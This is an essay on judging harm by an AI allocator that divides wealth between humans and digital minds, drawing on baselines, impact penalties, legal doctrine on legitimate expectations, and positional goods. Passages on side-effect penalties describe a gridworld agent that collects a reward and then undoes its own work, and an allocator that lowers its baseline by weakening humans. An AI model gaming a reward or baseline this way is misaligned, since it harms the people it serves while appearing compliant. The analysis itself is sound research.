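An allocator cannot improve its record by later adopting a worse plan if we set the baseline before it acts. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses such a baseline to decide which of an AI agent's actions have side effects. It compares an action's effects on, for example, financial records and legal commitments with those of a null action or a "no-op", an action that a contract identifies in advance as doing nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses as a benchmark the best result a system could achieve without any information about its environment or what people want. It treats this as the value of the designer's starting point before anyone deploys an AI.

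A fixed baseline can go out of date. If we fix it at the original 100 units, it has the same faults as a simple before-and-after test, because it leaves out any growth the allocator diverts and can lead us to blame the allocator for losses it didn't cause.

People also have to agree on the baseline. Mohseni recommends binding AI to future terms while humans can still halt the transition to more capable, independent systems, because terms set later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. This is sensible, but it will not help humans who are already in a weak position when they negotiate the baseline.

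Another approach compares an AI agent with one that always leaves decisions to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes this proposal to a blog post by Kosoy. An allocator could not lower this baseline by changing its own plans, but it could do so by weakening humans. Humans who had lost their land or forgotten how to run the economy would do badly if the allocator left the decisions to them.

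### Baselines for side effects

AI researchers have met similar problems when trying to stop an agent from causing unnecessary damage while it does a task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward based on how much its surroundings differ from a baseline state. They tested three baselines in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares.

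The starting-state baseline is how things were when the agent began. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. With two of the three measures of difference tested, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, because eating it would have been an irreversible change from the starting state. An allocator with a similar penalty for changes to the humans' original 100 units might stop them from spending or giving away what they own.

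The inaction baseline is how things would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent then has no reason to interfere with the sushi, since the person would have eaten it anyway. But in another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Similarly, suppose humans would have had 150 units without an allocator. An allocator rewarded for raising that to 200 could collect the reward and then take back 50.

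The stepwise-inaction baseline is how things would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. This baseline includes the effects of earlier actions, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. When Krakovna and colleagues combined it with either of their two better measures of difference, the agent avoided the bad behaviour in both gridworlds. To account for delayed effects, they also compared how both situations would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

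An allocator with this kind of penalty would have a reason not to write a program that later cuts human holdings. But once the program was running, leaving it alone would incur no further penalty. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), describes a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding incentives for an agent to undo what it has done. Some undoing is desirable, such as cancelling a harmful program, but it is bad if the agent puts the vase back on the belt.

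The baseline also fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. They point out that the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Similarly, if an allocator sends humans a monthly payment, and doing nothing means sending no payment, it can cut the payment almost to zero without doing worse than the baseline.

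For the car, they suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task. For the allocator, the equivalent might be repeating last month's payment, increasing it in line with ordinary growth, or paying the announced tenth, so we would again have to choose among the baselines we started with.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, partly because it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty". This makes sense for a robot that can safely stand still, but an allocator that let people starve by doing nothing would also incur no penalty.

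The evidence for these baselines comes mostly from very small environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing penalties of this kind are hard to apply to advanced AI agents, which work in settings that nobody can fully observe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* explains that researchers generally use these penalties to measure and limit an agent's impact, not to judge how well it performs. An allocator could therefore have little measured impact and still treat humans badly.

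### When the fallback plan is a real constraint

The allocator's best reply is that it may have had no better fallback. Suppose digital minds produce nearly everything and will stop working if humans get more than 200 units, leaving only a reserve of 50. The fallback would then reflect what the allocator could provide, and humans would need to know it before deciding whether to accept the 200. It would be unfair to compare the allocator with one that could give them 1,000.

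The test is whether the allocator could have done better. Sincerity alone is not enough, since Knight really would have torn off Phil's arms. If the allocator could have given 1,000 units but would otherwise have given 50, the 50 shows only how badly it was prepared to behave. If it can't give more because it earlier removed the option, that limit may excuse its choice today but not its decision to remove the option. It should still choose 200 over 50 today, just as the poisoner should still knock the glass away.

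Some limits an allocator places on itself may also be good for everyone. Humans and digital minds might agree in advance that if they cannot settle on a division, each side will get only a small emergency payment until they do. This would give both a reason to compromise. Humans could hardly complain later that the low payment was a trick if they had helped choose it and were free to refuse.

An auditor can therefore ask where the rest of the economy would go under the fallback plan. If only 50 units would exist, the allocator is describing a shortage. If 10,000 would exist and digital minds would get the other 9,950, the allocator still has to explain why humans could not have had more. Digital minds might own those units, or the allocator might have promised the units to them, but then the justification would be their claim to the units rather than the allocator's plan. The auditor could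 also check when the allocator adopted the plan and whether it had any use for the plan except as a comparison.

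## Expectations that give people a claim

An auditor who finds that the allocator could have handed over 1,000 units still has to decide whether announcing that figure gave humans a claim to it. Expecting something, as in Nozick's "expected course of events", can mean predicting it or thinking that morality requires it, and people predict many things that nobody owes them.

In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, the political theorist Alexander Brown combines the two meanings. In his view, people have a legitimate expectation if they believe that somebody will do something and ought to do it, and have good grounds for both beliefs. Theories of legitimate expectations differ mainly over what counts as good grounds.

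### Security and justice

The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in *Principles of the Civil Code* that the main purpose of law was to give people security. People can plan because they look ahead, and he called expectation "a chain which unites our present and our future existence". He concluded that events, so far as they depend on the law, should match the expectations the law has created. When they don't, people suffer a distinct evil, the "pain of disappointed expectation".

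Bentham also held that merely lacking some piece of wealth is a "negative evil, and nothing more". That describes humans who lack 800 units nobody had led them to expect, but not humans who had planned around a law that gave them those units. To avoid disappointing people, a law should exist before they form their expectations. Bentham made this his first condition for a good law, and he considered it the hardest to meet. An allocator that meant to give humans 200 units should therefore have told them so before they expected more.

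Brown objects that customs can support expectations too. People may have built homes on unused land because owners there customarily left settlers alone, and it may be right to protect the settlers even if the owners suddenly enforce their legal rights. He also thinks a theory based on law fails to explain why legal backing should make an expectation legitimate.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls appealed to justice instead. He held that people who have done their part in a just system have a right to what its public rules led them to expect. Allen Buchanan, writing in 1975, took Rawls to mean that unjust institutions cannot create legitimate expectations. He pointed out that, because Rawls wanted institutions to benefit the worst-off as much as possible, new information about how to help them could suddenly make a just system unjust, and everyone's expectations would lose their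 legitimacy at once. Brown replies that Rawls was describing an ideally just society and never said what people may expect in an unjust one. But the problem remains for anyone who does think that unjust institutions cannot create legitimate expectations. On that view, humans who had borrowed against the announced tenth would lose their claim as soon as someone found a better use for the units.

### Authorities that cause expectations

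In *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) require only that institutions be just enough to be legitimate, because hardly any institution is perfectly just. They discuss people in rich countries who have planned their careers, homes and travel around high carbon emissions. In 2000 those countries emitted 11.4 tons of carbon dioxide per person. Meyer and Sanklecha calculate that an equal share of a tolerable total would be 0.6 to 2 tons, so people who expect to keep emitting as before expect more than their fair share.

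They think this expectation can still be legitimate in two senses. It is epistemically legitimate if people have good reasons to believe it will come true. Somebody who wakes up convinced that Austria will give them €50 million has no such reasons and cannot complain when the money doesn't arrive. It is politically legitimate as long as the laws of a legitimate state allow people to act on it, but the state can change those laws. By this standard, an allocator with legitimate authority could cancel the humans' claim to a tenth by lawfully amending its announcement.

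Brown thinks the claim should survive the amendment. On his responsibility-based account, an expectation about a public authority is legitimate if and only if the authority had taken on the job of deciding the matter and was responsible for people's belief about what it would do. People have little choice but to base their plans on what such an authority tells them.

An authority can cause the belief intentionally, for example by making a promise, or negligently, by letting a practice continue without warning people that it is about to change. Trafford Council in England knew for about a year that a woman was using care payments to employ a relative, against its policy. It did nothing, then gave her four weeks' notice that it would stop the payments. The local government ombudsman found that she and the relative had a legitimate expectation. If an authority has only continued a practice,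 without negligence or a promise, Brown thinks people can expect at most a fair procedure before the authority changes it.

These theories, together with the law, suggest four tests of an expectation:

- The institutions behind it are just, or at least just enough.
- The person who holds it has good reason to believe it will come true.
- An authority with responsibility for the matter led them to believe it.
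- They relied on it, by spending something or giving something up.

The announced tenth easily passes the third test, since the allocator decides the division and chose to announce a figure. Whether it passes the first depends partly on who owns what digital minds produce. Whether it passes the second is less clear. If buyers thought there was only an even chance that humans would get the 1,000 units, a well-informed household could only half believe the announcement. If an allocator had broken so many promises that nobody believed it, nobody would have a legitimate expectation under the second test. It would be odd if an allocator could escape its promises by being known to break them, so the second test makes more sense as a limit on how much people should risk by relying on a promise.

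### What English courts protect

Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, moved into a nursing home called Mardon House after the local health authority promised her and a few other patients that they could live there for as long as they chose. The authority later decided to close it. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal ruled that breaking the promise was so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. English courts already protected procedural expectations, such as being consulted before a decision. Coughlan had a substantive legitimate expectation, in her case of keeping the home itself.

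Under the court's ruling, an authority sometimes only has to take its promise into account before breaking it, and sometimes has to consult people first. In the strongest cases, the court itself weighs the unfairness of breaking the promise against the public interest. Coughlan's case was stronger because the promise concerned her home, the authority had made it to only a few people, and keeping it would probably cost only money. The claim to the announced tenth looks weaker, because the allocator made the promise to all humans and can keep it only by taking 800 units from digital minds.

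General policies give people less protection than individual promises. *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* describes a case in which the British government withdrew a discretionary scheme for compensating victims of miscarriages of justice, without notice or consultation. In 2008 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by people who said they would have qualified but had not yet applied, because nobody had specifically assured them that the scheme would continue. A mistaken statement may not give people a claim either. Brown cites *Begbie* (2000), in which the court stressed that the education secretary's statements about funded school places showed error and incompetence, not an intention to announce a new policy. If an allocator's chatbot wrongly told one household that it would get 5,000 units, the household would probably have no claim to them.

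Courts also consider whether an authority had the power to do what it said it would. In English, Irish and European Union law, an authority cannot create a legitimate expectation by exceeding its legal powers, though Dutch courts can take a different view. The allocator may have exceeded its powers if digital minds own what they produce. Brown would still call the humans' expectation legitimate because the allocator caused it, but he accepts that the allocator's lack of power can be a reason for a court not to enforce the expectation.

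Daly, in *A Pluralist Account of Deference and Legitimate Expectations*, notes that judges have appealed both to fairness to individuals and to good administration. The second reason can apply even when the first is weak. If every human had ignored the announcement, breaking it might do little to any of them, but it would still make people less willing to plan around the next one. *Stuck at a Crossroad?* (2021) argues that English law needs both the certainty of narrow rules and the flexibility of broader principles. Clear rules would be especially useful to an allocator, because it could then work out in advance which statements it would have to honour.

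### Expectation losses and reliance losses

Even if humans have a claim, it may be for much less than the missing 800 units. In a 1936 article on damages for broken contracts, Lon Fuller and William Perdue distinguished two ways to measure what a promisee has lost. An expectation loss is the gap between what the promisee has and what they would have had if the promisor had kept the promise. A reliance loss is how much worse off the promisee is than if the promisor had never made it.

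Humans expected 1,000 units and got 200, so their expectation loss is 800. Suppose ten households share the human holding equally, so each expected 100 units and got 20. Only one household relied on this expectation, borrowing 30 units to build a workshop that it now lacks the resources to finish. If the half-built workshop is worthless, that household has an expectation loss of 80 units and a reliance loss of 30. The allocator would need 800 units to compensate all ten households for their expectation losses, but only 30 to compensate for reliance losses.

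The smaller loss is much easier to recognise as harm. The household has 20 units and owes 30, so it is worse off than before digital minds arrived, when it had 10. It is also worse off than it would have been without the announcement, and it is below subsistence. The temporal, counterfactual and non-comparative accounts therefore all imply that it was harmed. Its neighbours, who spent nothing, are worse off only in comparison with what they would have had if the allocator had kept its word.

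Fuller and Perdue likewise thought that reliance losses gave people a stronger claim to a court's help, because compensation for an expectation loss gives them something they never had. But they also saw a reason for courts to award the larger amount, which is that people who rely on a promise often give up other opportunities, and those losses are hard to prove. Suppose humans could have claimed open land worth 400 units, but left it to digital minds because they expected the tenth. Their reliance loss on the land would be 400 units, but a court would have to guess whether they would otherwise have claimed it.

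A reliance loss can also include property that somebody destroyed because of an expectation. UEA Politics' *Legitimate expectations* describes a school that expects government funding and knocks down an old building to make room for a new one. A month later, a new minister cancels the funding. The school has lost the money it spent on bulldozers and whatever the old building was worth to it.

If only reliance mattered, the household that borrowed 30 units would have a claim, and a neighbour who sensibly waited would have none. People would also have a reason to spend quickly after any announcement to strengthen their claims. Courts can reduce this problem by compensating only reasonable reliance, so that a household that borrowed after the allocator had warned of a review would do so at its own risk. On Brown's account, people can have a legitimate expectation without having relied on it.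 But Brown would let agencies frustrate legitimate expectations for the public good if they pay "adequate compensation". In the numerical case, adequate compensation could be 30 units or 800, depending on how we measure it.

### Unjust expectations

A test that counts only just expectations can be accused of circularity, much as moralized baselines can. If we must first know whether it was just for humans to have 1,000 units, their expectation seems to add nothing.

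But justice may permit more than one division. If humans could justly have anything from 100 units to 1,000, an announcement of 1,000 settles which amount to plan around, just as a traffic law settles which side of the road to drive on. Rawls thought that what people are due very often depends on institutions in this way. This reply fails only if justice already requires one exact amount for humans, such as the 10 units of an equal split.

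If unjust expectations count too, they can protect privilege. In a later chapter, Bentham says the lawmaker's first duty is to maintain the existing distribution of property. He accepts that a person who farms land may be an owner in one country and a slave in another, and says security requires preserving both arrangements. Rosen (2005) discusses a critic who argues that Bentham never reconciled security of property with equality, which may be why he avoided writing about slavery at length.

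Slaveholders' expectations passed three of the four tests. The historian Perrone quotes Gavin Wright's point that people in the United States accepted and enforced slaveholders' property rights, and made economic decisions on the assumption that slavery would last. Slaveholders therefore had good reason to believe it would last, the state had encouraged that belief, and they had invested accordingly. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies, it set up a £20 million fund to compensate slave-owners, which was more than a third of the government's annual budget, according to *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*. The enslaved people received no compensation.

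Brown can say that justice easily outweighed the slaveholders' claim, but he also holds that an expectation may keep some legitimacy after an authority justly frustrates it. It is hard to believe that slaveholders had even a weak claim to keep people enslaved. At most, they could complain that the state had encouraged them to invest, and the state owed far more to the people they had enslaved.

An unjust expectation can still be a reason to make a change gently. In *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice* (2014), Meyer and Sanklecha argue that frustrating people's expectations about emissions would significantly harm them. They say that governments should take this harm into account and disrupt people's lives as little as an effective climate policy allows, though their earlier paper doesn't conclude that these expectations entitle people to emit as much as they like. Minimizing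 disruption is sensible for commuters who need time to replace their cars. But slaveholders' expectations would have been a poor reason to abolish slavery slowly, because delay would have kept people enslaved for longer.

Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *Legitimate Expectations*, suggest a narrower standard. A departure from what justice otherwise requires might be justified if frustrating an expectation would undermine someone's ability to plan, infringe their basic moral rights or impose an extreme burden on them. They add that people should be warned so that they can avoid the loss. The household with the unfinished workshop might meet this standard, but its neighbours, who have twice what they started with, probably would not.

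### A share humans have always had

Humans held the whole economy until digital minds arrived, but that history gives them only a weak claim to any fixed share, even if they expected to keep most of it. Property law protected their 100 units but never guaranteed that they would remain the whole economy. Nobody with authority told humans they would keep a particular percentage. Even if an allocator had always left them with everything, Brown's account would by itself entitle them only to a fair procedure, such as consultation before the allocator changed the division. They would have a stronger claim if the allocator knew a change was coming and failed to warn them.

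It may not be reasonable for humans to predict that they will keep their share. Meyer and Sanklecha say that people can reasonably expect the status quo to continue only if they lack good reasons to think it will change radically. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, predict that labour's share of income will fall steeply once AI can perform every essential task. Someone who doubts that such AI is coming can still reasonably expect wages to remain important. But as more people accept these forecasts, it becomes harder for anyone to say that a smaller human share came as a surprise.

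In climate policy, a rule called grandfathering would give larger future emission rights to countries that emitted more in the past. According to E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves*, philosophers have overwhelmingly rejected this approach. Humans who claim a large share of the new economy because they held all of the old one make a similar argument. The settlers on unused land have a better case, because they built particular homes and stand to lose them, while humans in the numerical case lose nothing they had.

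### Proposals to share AI wealth

Published proposals for sharing the wealth from AI give people something more definite to hope for. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main ones by how much control they give citizens over capital. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. A sovereign wealth fund owns capital for the public and pays out the dividends. Under universal basic capital, citizens own assets themselves, such as shares in AI companies. At the extreme, citizens could also have devices to switch off some of the machinery they own.

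Growiec and colleagues argue that universal basic capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital, is most likely to reduce inequality permanently. But proposing a policy does not promise anyone a payment, and neither their paper nor Trammell and Ho's specifies what anyone will receive. Trammell and Ho deliberately set aside how much of national income the government should redistribute, so their comparison gives no figure from which to calculate an expectation loss. They list Elon Musk, Vinod Khosla and Geoffrey Hinton among those who have endorsed a basic income, but endorsing a government payment does not commit the endorser to pay it.

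Even statements from the responsible authority may be too general to create a claim. In 2015, the General Court of the European Union rejected a claim by Italian investors who had expected the European Central Bank to keep accepting Greek government bonds as collateral. As Brown explains, the bank had made only general statements and had said clearly that it did not control the relevant events. Someone who stopped saving for retirement after reading an economist's proposal would have a much weaker case.

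A government would pass the third test if it enacted a basic income and told citizens to plan around it. An AI company that controlled most production might also pass if it promised humans a tenth, but it would probably have to do so openly, because Brown doubts that we can ordinarily hold businesses responsible for expectations they merely fail to correct.

Ownership would give people a more secure claim than an expectation of being paid. Trammell and Ho point out that shareholders can receive dividends wherever a company moves, whereas people on a basic income depend on the state's continued support. If humans owned a tenth of all productive capital and it paid out in proportion, they would receive 1,000 units as owners. An allocator that cut them to 200 would be taking income their property had earned, not just giving them less than they had hoped for.

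### What digital minds may expect

Digital minds received 9,800 units, more than the 9,000 the announcement implied, so they have no complaint. But suppose they spend the extra 800 units on running copies of themselves, and the allocator then decides to honour its promise to humans. If a digital mind needs a 120th of what a human needs, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example, 800 units can support 2,400 copies for each human. Taking the units back could mean deleting the copies, whereas humans would only go without wealth they had never held. This would give the allocator a strong reason to compensate humans out of later growth instead. That reason would be weaker if the digital minds had made the copies after learning that the units were in dispute, though the copies themselves would not be to blame.

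Copying can also multiply expectations. If an allocator promises a digital mind one unit a year and the mind then makes 999 copies of itself, all 1,000 minds will remember the promise. It would be unreasonable to make the allocator give 1,000 units a year because the recipient had copied itself. The allocator could prevent the confusion by saying in advance that copies must share the one unit.

The designers of digital minds might choose what those minds expect. A mind built to expect 5,000 units would have no better reason for its belief than the person waiting for €50 million from Austria, so it would fail the second test. On Brown's account, it might still have a claim against an allocator that had deliberately built it that way. A mind built to expect nothing raises the same problem that lowered hopes did for Shiffrin's account of harm. It would be strange if an allocator could owe digital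 minds less by designing them to expect little, or owe humans less by warning them early that they would starve. A warning can prevent people from acquiring a new claim, but it cannot remove their existing claim to subsistence.

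## Goods whose value depends on relative holdings

Forty units are enough to keep humans alive only if prices don't rise. If digital minds want the same land and energy that humans need, they can bid up the price, and 200 units may then buy humans less than 100 once did.

The economist Fred Hirsch called goods that cause this problem positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), but he never clearly defined the term. Tyssedal (2025) concludes in *What is a positional good?* that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Examples include seafront and Old Master paintings, which, unlike shirts, do not become more plentiful as technology improves. Sometimes the limit comes from crowding, as when a new suburb cuts an older one off from the open country that made it pleasant. When more people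 want such a good than can have it, access usually depends on how they rank in something else, such as income.

### A hundred plots of land

Suppose there are 100 plots of land in the numerical case. A public authority leases them to the highest bidders each year, and everyone spends a tenth of their holdings on land. Before digital minds arrive, humans spend 10 of their 100 units and lease every plot for 0.1 units each. Afterwards, humans and digital minds together spend 1,000 units on the same 100 plots, so each plot costs 10 units. Humans now spend 20 units on land, twice as much as before, but get only two plots.

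Humans would get two plots whatever fraction of their holdings everyone spent on land, because their share of the land would equal their 2% share of all holdings. But the fraction affects whether they are worse off overall. Economists often represent the well-being of someone who spends a fixed fraction f on land by adding the logarithms of their land and their other goods, with weights of f and 1 − f. If other prices stay the same, human well-being changes by ln 2 − f × ln 100. When f is a tenth, humans gain 0.23, a third of the 0.69 they seemed to gain when we ignored prices. When f is above about 15%, they lose, although they own twice as much.

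The comparison with a world without digital minds reverses at an even lower value of f. In that world, humans would have had 150 units and all the land, so they are worse off with 200 units and two plots if f is above about 7%. If f is 10%, humans are therefore better off than before digital minds arrived but worse off than if digital minds had never arrived.

If humans need five plots for all of them to live decently and they have only two, even a non-comparative account implies that they have suffered harm. It is harder to tell who harmed them, because each digital mind's bid raises the price only slightly.

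Humans could spend a larger fraction on land. This is a good reply in an economy of 10,000 units, where they could outbid digital minds for five plots with about 52 units and have 148 left for everything else, compared with 90 before. But if the economy grew beyond 38,200 units while humans still had 200, they could not lease five plots even by spending everything they had.

The subsistence level also rises. Suppose the original 40 units included half a unit for five plots. Those plots now cost about 52 units, so humans need about 91 to subsist. They can still manage on 200, but the fallback plan would leave them with 50, which seemed safely above subsistence and is now far below it.

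This assumes that humans lease the land. If they had owned all 100 plots, they could have collected 1,000 units in rent, as much as the announced tenth. They could have kept ten plots by spending a tenth of that on land. A rise in the price of a scarce good hurts people who have to buy it and helps people who already own it.

### Competition for rank

Most philosophers who write about positional goods instead use a definition from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift. They call a good positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in its distribution, as Brighouse explained in *More on Positional Goods* (2004). Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence. Land need not be positional in this sense, because a field can grow the same number of potatoes no matter how many fields other people have. But money for leasing land is positional,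 because how much land it can lease depends on how much money other bidders have.

Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's concept is more basic because it explains why rank matters. For example, ten people might compete for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If everybody studies for another two years, the same three people get the jobs, and all ten have spent two more years qualifying for them. Hirsch thought this kind of competition tends to be wasteful.

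If three digital minds with better qualifications apply, no human gets an attractive job, however much more education humans have than before. A smaller holding still buys some land in the land auction, but an applicant who ranks fourth gets none of these jobs. Similarly, in a lawsuit, a human who can afford twice as much legal advice as before may still lose to a digital mind that can afford a hundred times as much.

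### The cost of taking part

People can also become less able to do things even when no one outbids or outranks them. In a society where most families have cars, public transport may be so bad that a family without one can't get around. Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, uses this example to show that the family might be worse off than it would have been in a poorer society. Similarly, if most people own freezers, shops may change in ways that make life harder for people without one.

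Social expectations can have the same effect. Adam Smith observed that a respectable labourer in eighteenth-century England would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes or a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, suggests that people now need a smartphone or at least internet access, a credit card and an address. If digital minds ran most offices and answered only machine-formatted requests, humans might have to pay a digital assistant to deal with those offices.

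Sen's lecture was partly a response to the sociologist Peter Townsend. A survey of York in 1951 had found that less than 3% of the city's working-class population was poor, down from 31% in 1936 by the same standard. Townsend thought such standards were out of date. He set the poverty line 40% above the basic rate of national assistance, plus rent, and found that as many as one in seven Britons were poor in 1960. He later argued that the necessities of life change as a society changes, so there is no absolute need. He suggested raising or lowering the standard of sufficiency with average real income, for lack of a better criterion.

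Sen agreed that the old standards had made people complacent, but he thought poverty still had an absolute core. During the Dutch famine of 1944–45, hunger was so widespread that a purely relative measure might have missed it. Conversely, a person who can buy one Cadillac a day isn't poor just because the neighbours can buy two.

Sen reconciled the two views by distinguishing commodities from capabilities, which are the things a person is able to do or be. A bicycle is a commodity, and being able to get around is a capability it gives people who can ride. In his view, poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities but often relative in terms of commodities. Smith's labourer needs to be free of shame, not less ashamed than other people, and in England that takes leather shoes. Having less income than others can therefore leave a person without a capability in absolute terms.

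In *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty* (1985), Townsend replied that even Sen's absolute core, including the need for food, is relative to society. Someone who digs ditches all day, for example, needs more food than someone who works at a desk. But Sen had already pointed out that an absolute need can change over time. Toru Yamamori regards the dispute as an unfortunate misunderstanding between two scholars who both drew on Smith. That seems right about shoes and cars, but the difference between an absolute and a purely relative standard would matter a great deal in an economy with digital minds.

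If people count as poor when they have less than 60% of the median income, nobody would be poor under an equal split per head, yet humans would starve on their 10 units. Townsend's provisional rule has a similar result if we apply it to the average across humans and digital minds. With 999 digital minds for each human, that average falls to a tenth of what humans had before, so the standard of sufficiency would fall from 40 units to 4. Townsend did not have such a population in mind, and his idea of deprivation, as Sen acknowledged, was much richer than a comparison of incomes. Still, these figures strongly support an absolute standard for capabilities.

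Sen also criticised using the level of state benefits as the poverty line. Raising benefits to help poor people would then increase the number of people counted as poor, and cutting benefits would reduce it. An allocator that defined a human minimum as whatever it guaranteed could likewise reduce measured poverty by guaranteeing less.

Humans with 200 units might have plenty of food but be unable to take part in their community. Mark Peacock argues that Sen's approach allows for such "affluent poor". It is less obvious which community to use as the standard. If humans have their own schools, shops and festivals, they might take part fully in human society while spending very little by the standards of digital minds. They would need much more if they had to go through institutions designed for digital minds to see a doctor or find work.

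### What digital minds would want

A larger economy makes a good harder for humans to get only if digital minds also want that good or something used to make it. Growiec and colleagues describe a possible future with two economies, in which advanced AI owns and accumulates capital alongside humans. The human share of the economy gradually vanishes, even though AI respects human property. They warn that two economies on a finite planet may conflict over energy, land or minerals, unless the AI economy operates entirely in space.

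Of these goods, land best fits Hirsch's definition. Digital minds could build more power stations and open new mines, so energy and minerals might be scarce for only a few years, depending on whether supply grew faster than the number of digital minds. Political attention is harder to increase because a legislature can debate only so many bills in a year. Wealthy groups may be able to buy influence over which bills it considers.

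Digital minds would presumably have little use for restaurant tables or primary school places, and most wouldn't compete to marry humans. But they could indirectly make some of these things more expensive by competing for the resources needed to provide them. For example, a digital mind could outbid a wheat farmer for a field on which to build solar panels.

New farming methods and taller buildings could also reduce how much land humans need. If they allowed all humans to live decently on two plots, humans with two would no longer be badly off by that standard. Tyssedal notes that a fixed supply matters much less when people have a good substitute. An allocator could therefore help humans by paying for such methods, even if it could not give them more land.

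### Would humans compare themselves with digital minds?

The sociologist W. G. Runciman, in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966), gave four conditions for being relatively deprived of something. A person must lack it, know of others who have it, want it, and believe they could realistically get it. Humans who had counted on the announced tenth could easily meet all four. They lack the other 800 units, know that digital minds have them, want them, and have heard the allocator say humans would get them. Someone born a century later might never have thought a tenth realistic and so would not meet the fourth condition.

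But people may not compare themselves with digital minds. Rose (2006) explains in *Social Comparisons and Social Order* that Runciman found people in Britain judged their incomes against a narrow range of others in similar situations. Few people, especially among those on low incomes, thought others were doing better than they were. Rose considers whether television and the internet have since widened these comparisons, but doubts that the lives of celebrities make people feel deprived. If Rose is right, people might care even less about the wealth of beings that never eat and can live through years in an afternoon. They would be more likely to compare themselves with a digital mind that did the same job as them for more money.

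Runciman also distinguished between people who feel deprived as individuals and people who feel that their group is deprived. Psychologists still measure the two separately, as in *Doubling down on deprivation* (Osborne et al., 2013). Humans in the numerical case divide their 200 units evenly, so no human has less than another. Any sense of deprivation would have to come from comparing humans as a group with digital minds, or from comparing humans' holdings with what the allocator announced.

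Runciman's conditions concern what people know and want, but the land example doesn't depend on either. A human who had never heard of digital minds would not be relatively deprived in Runciman's sense, but would still have to pay a hundred times as much for a plot.

### Envy and levelling down

Critics of equality often suspect that complaints about relative holdings rest on envy. They also object to levelling down, taking from people who are better off without giving to anyone else. If humans object simply because digital minds have 9,800 units, destroying most of those units would seem to satisfy them, though it might help nobody.

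People who object only to the gap itself may fairly be suspected of envy. Cass quotes John Rawls's view that envy can be reasonable if a person's position is so much lower that it wounds their self-respect, but this reply works only if humans compare themselves with digital minds. Humans who can't lease enough land can reply more simply that they want the land to live on, and would want it just as much if the other bidders were poor but numerous. Tyssedal similarly argues that Hirsch's goods in general can cause wasteful competition even among people who don't care about status.

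Another objection to *Social Limits to Growth* is that scarcity is a fact of life. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), a blog post, accepts that there will never be enough holiday homes in the Hamptons for everyone, but says Hirsch doesn't make a convincing case that this is a problem to solve. That is reasonable for holiday homes, but much less so for the five plots that humans need for a decent life, especially when there are 100 plots and someone has to decide how to share them.

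Brighouse and Swift argue that levelling down can help people when a good is positional. If the value of one person's education depends on how much others have, reducing other people's education should make hers worth more. Christopher Freiman's *Priority and Position* explains why this argument might persuade people who don't care about equality for its own sake, since they only have to care how well off each person is.

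Tyssedal replies with the example of the ten applicants. If the gaps in education shrink but the ranking doesn't change, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone has the same education, employers have to choose in some other way, and there are still only three jobs.

This reply works for rank but not for the land auction, where the size of the gap matters. If someone destroyed 6,000 of the digital minds' 9,800 units, humans would have 5% of all holdings and could lease five plots at the usual tenth. This would not be pure levelling down, because humans would be better off. But it would be very wasteful, and it could kill digital minds that depended on those units. The authority could get humans the same land by reserving five plots for them. Digital minds would then have 95 plots instead of 98 and would keep everything else. Humans who complain about access to land therefore have a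 reason to ask for land, but hardly any reason to want digital minds to be poorer.

Cass discusses two further ways to help people with less education than others without levelling down. One is to create more good jobs, which unequal education may itself encourage if it leads to new industries. The other is to make rank matter less, for example by requiring employers to ignore qualifications that a job doesn't need. But Cass thinks neither method can work for goods that consist in having a certain position. Growth can't give everyone first place in a race, and Cass argues that a person's status as a citizen is also such a good. So even humans with enough land might have a complaint if digital minds had a higher civic status.

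## Evidence on expectations, comparison and well-being

Humans who can lease all the land they need may still feel badly off, either because they expected 1,000 units or because digital minds have so much more. The logarithmic curve leaves these feelings out, since it gives 200 units the same value whether someone expected 1,000 or nothing. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure how much expectations and comparisons matter to people, and their results bear on whether missing out on 800 units would make anyone's life worse.

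### Adding expectations to utility

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, start from a reference point, the level against which a person experiences an outcome as a gain or a loss. In their model, a person's utility is

u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)),

where c is what the person gets, r is the reference point and m is the utility of consumption itself. The function μ turns the gap between the two consumption utilities into a feeling of gain or loss. A loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases, which economists call loss aversion.

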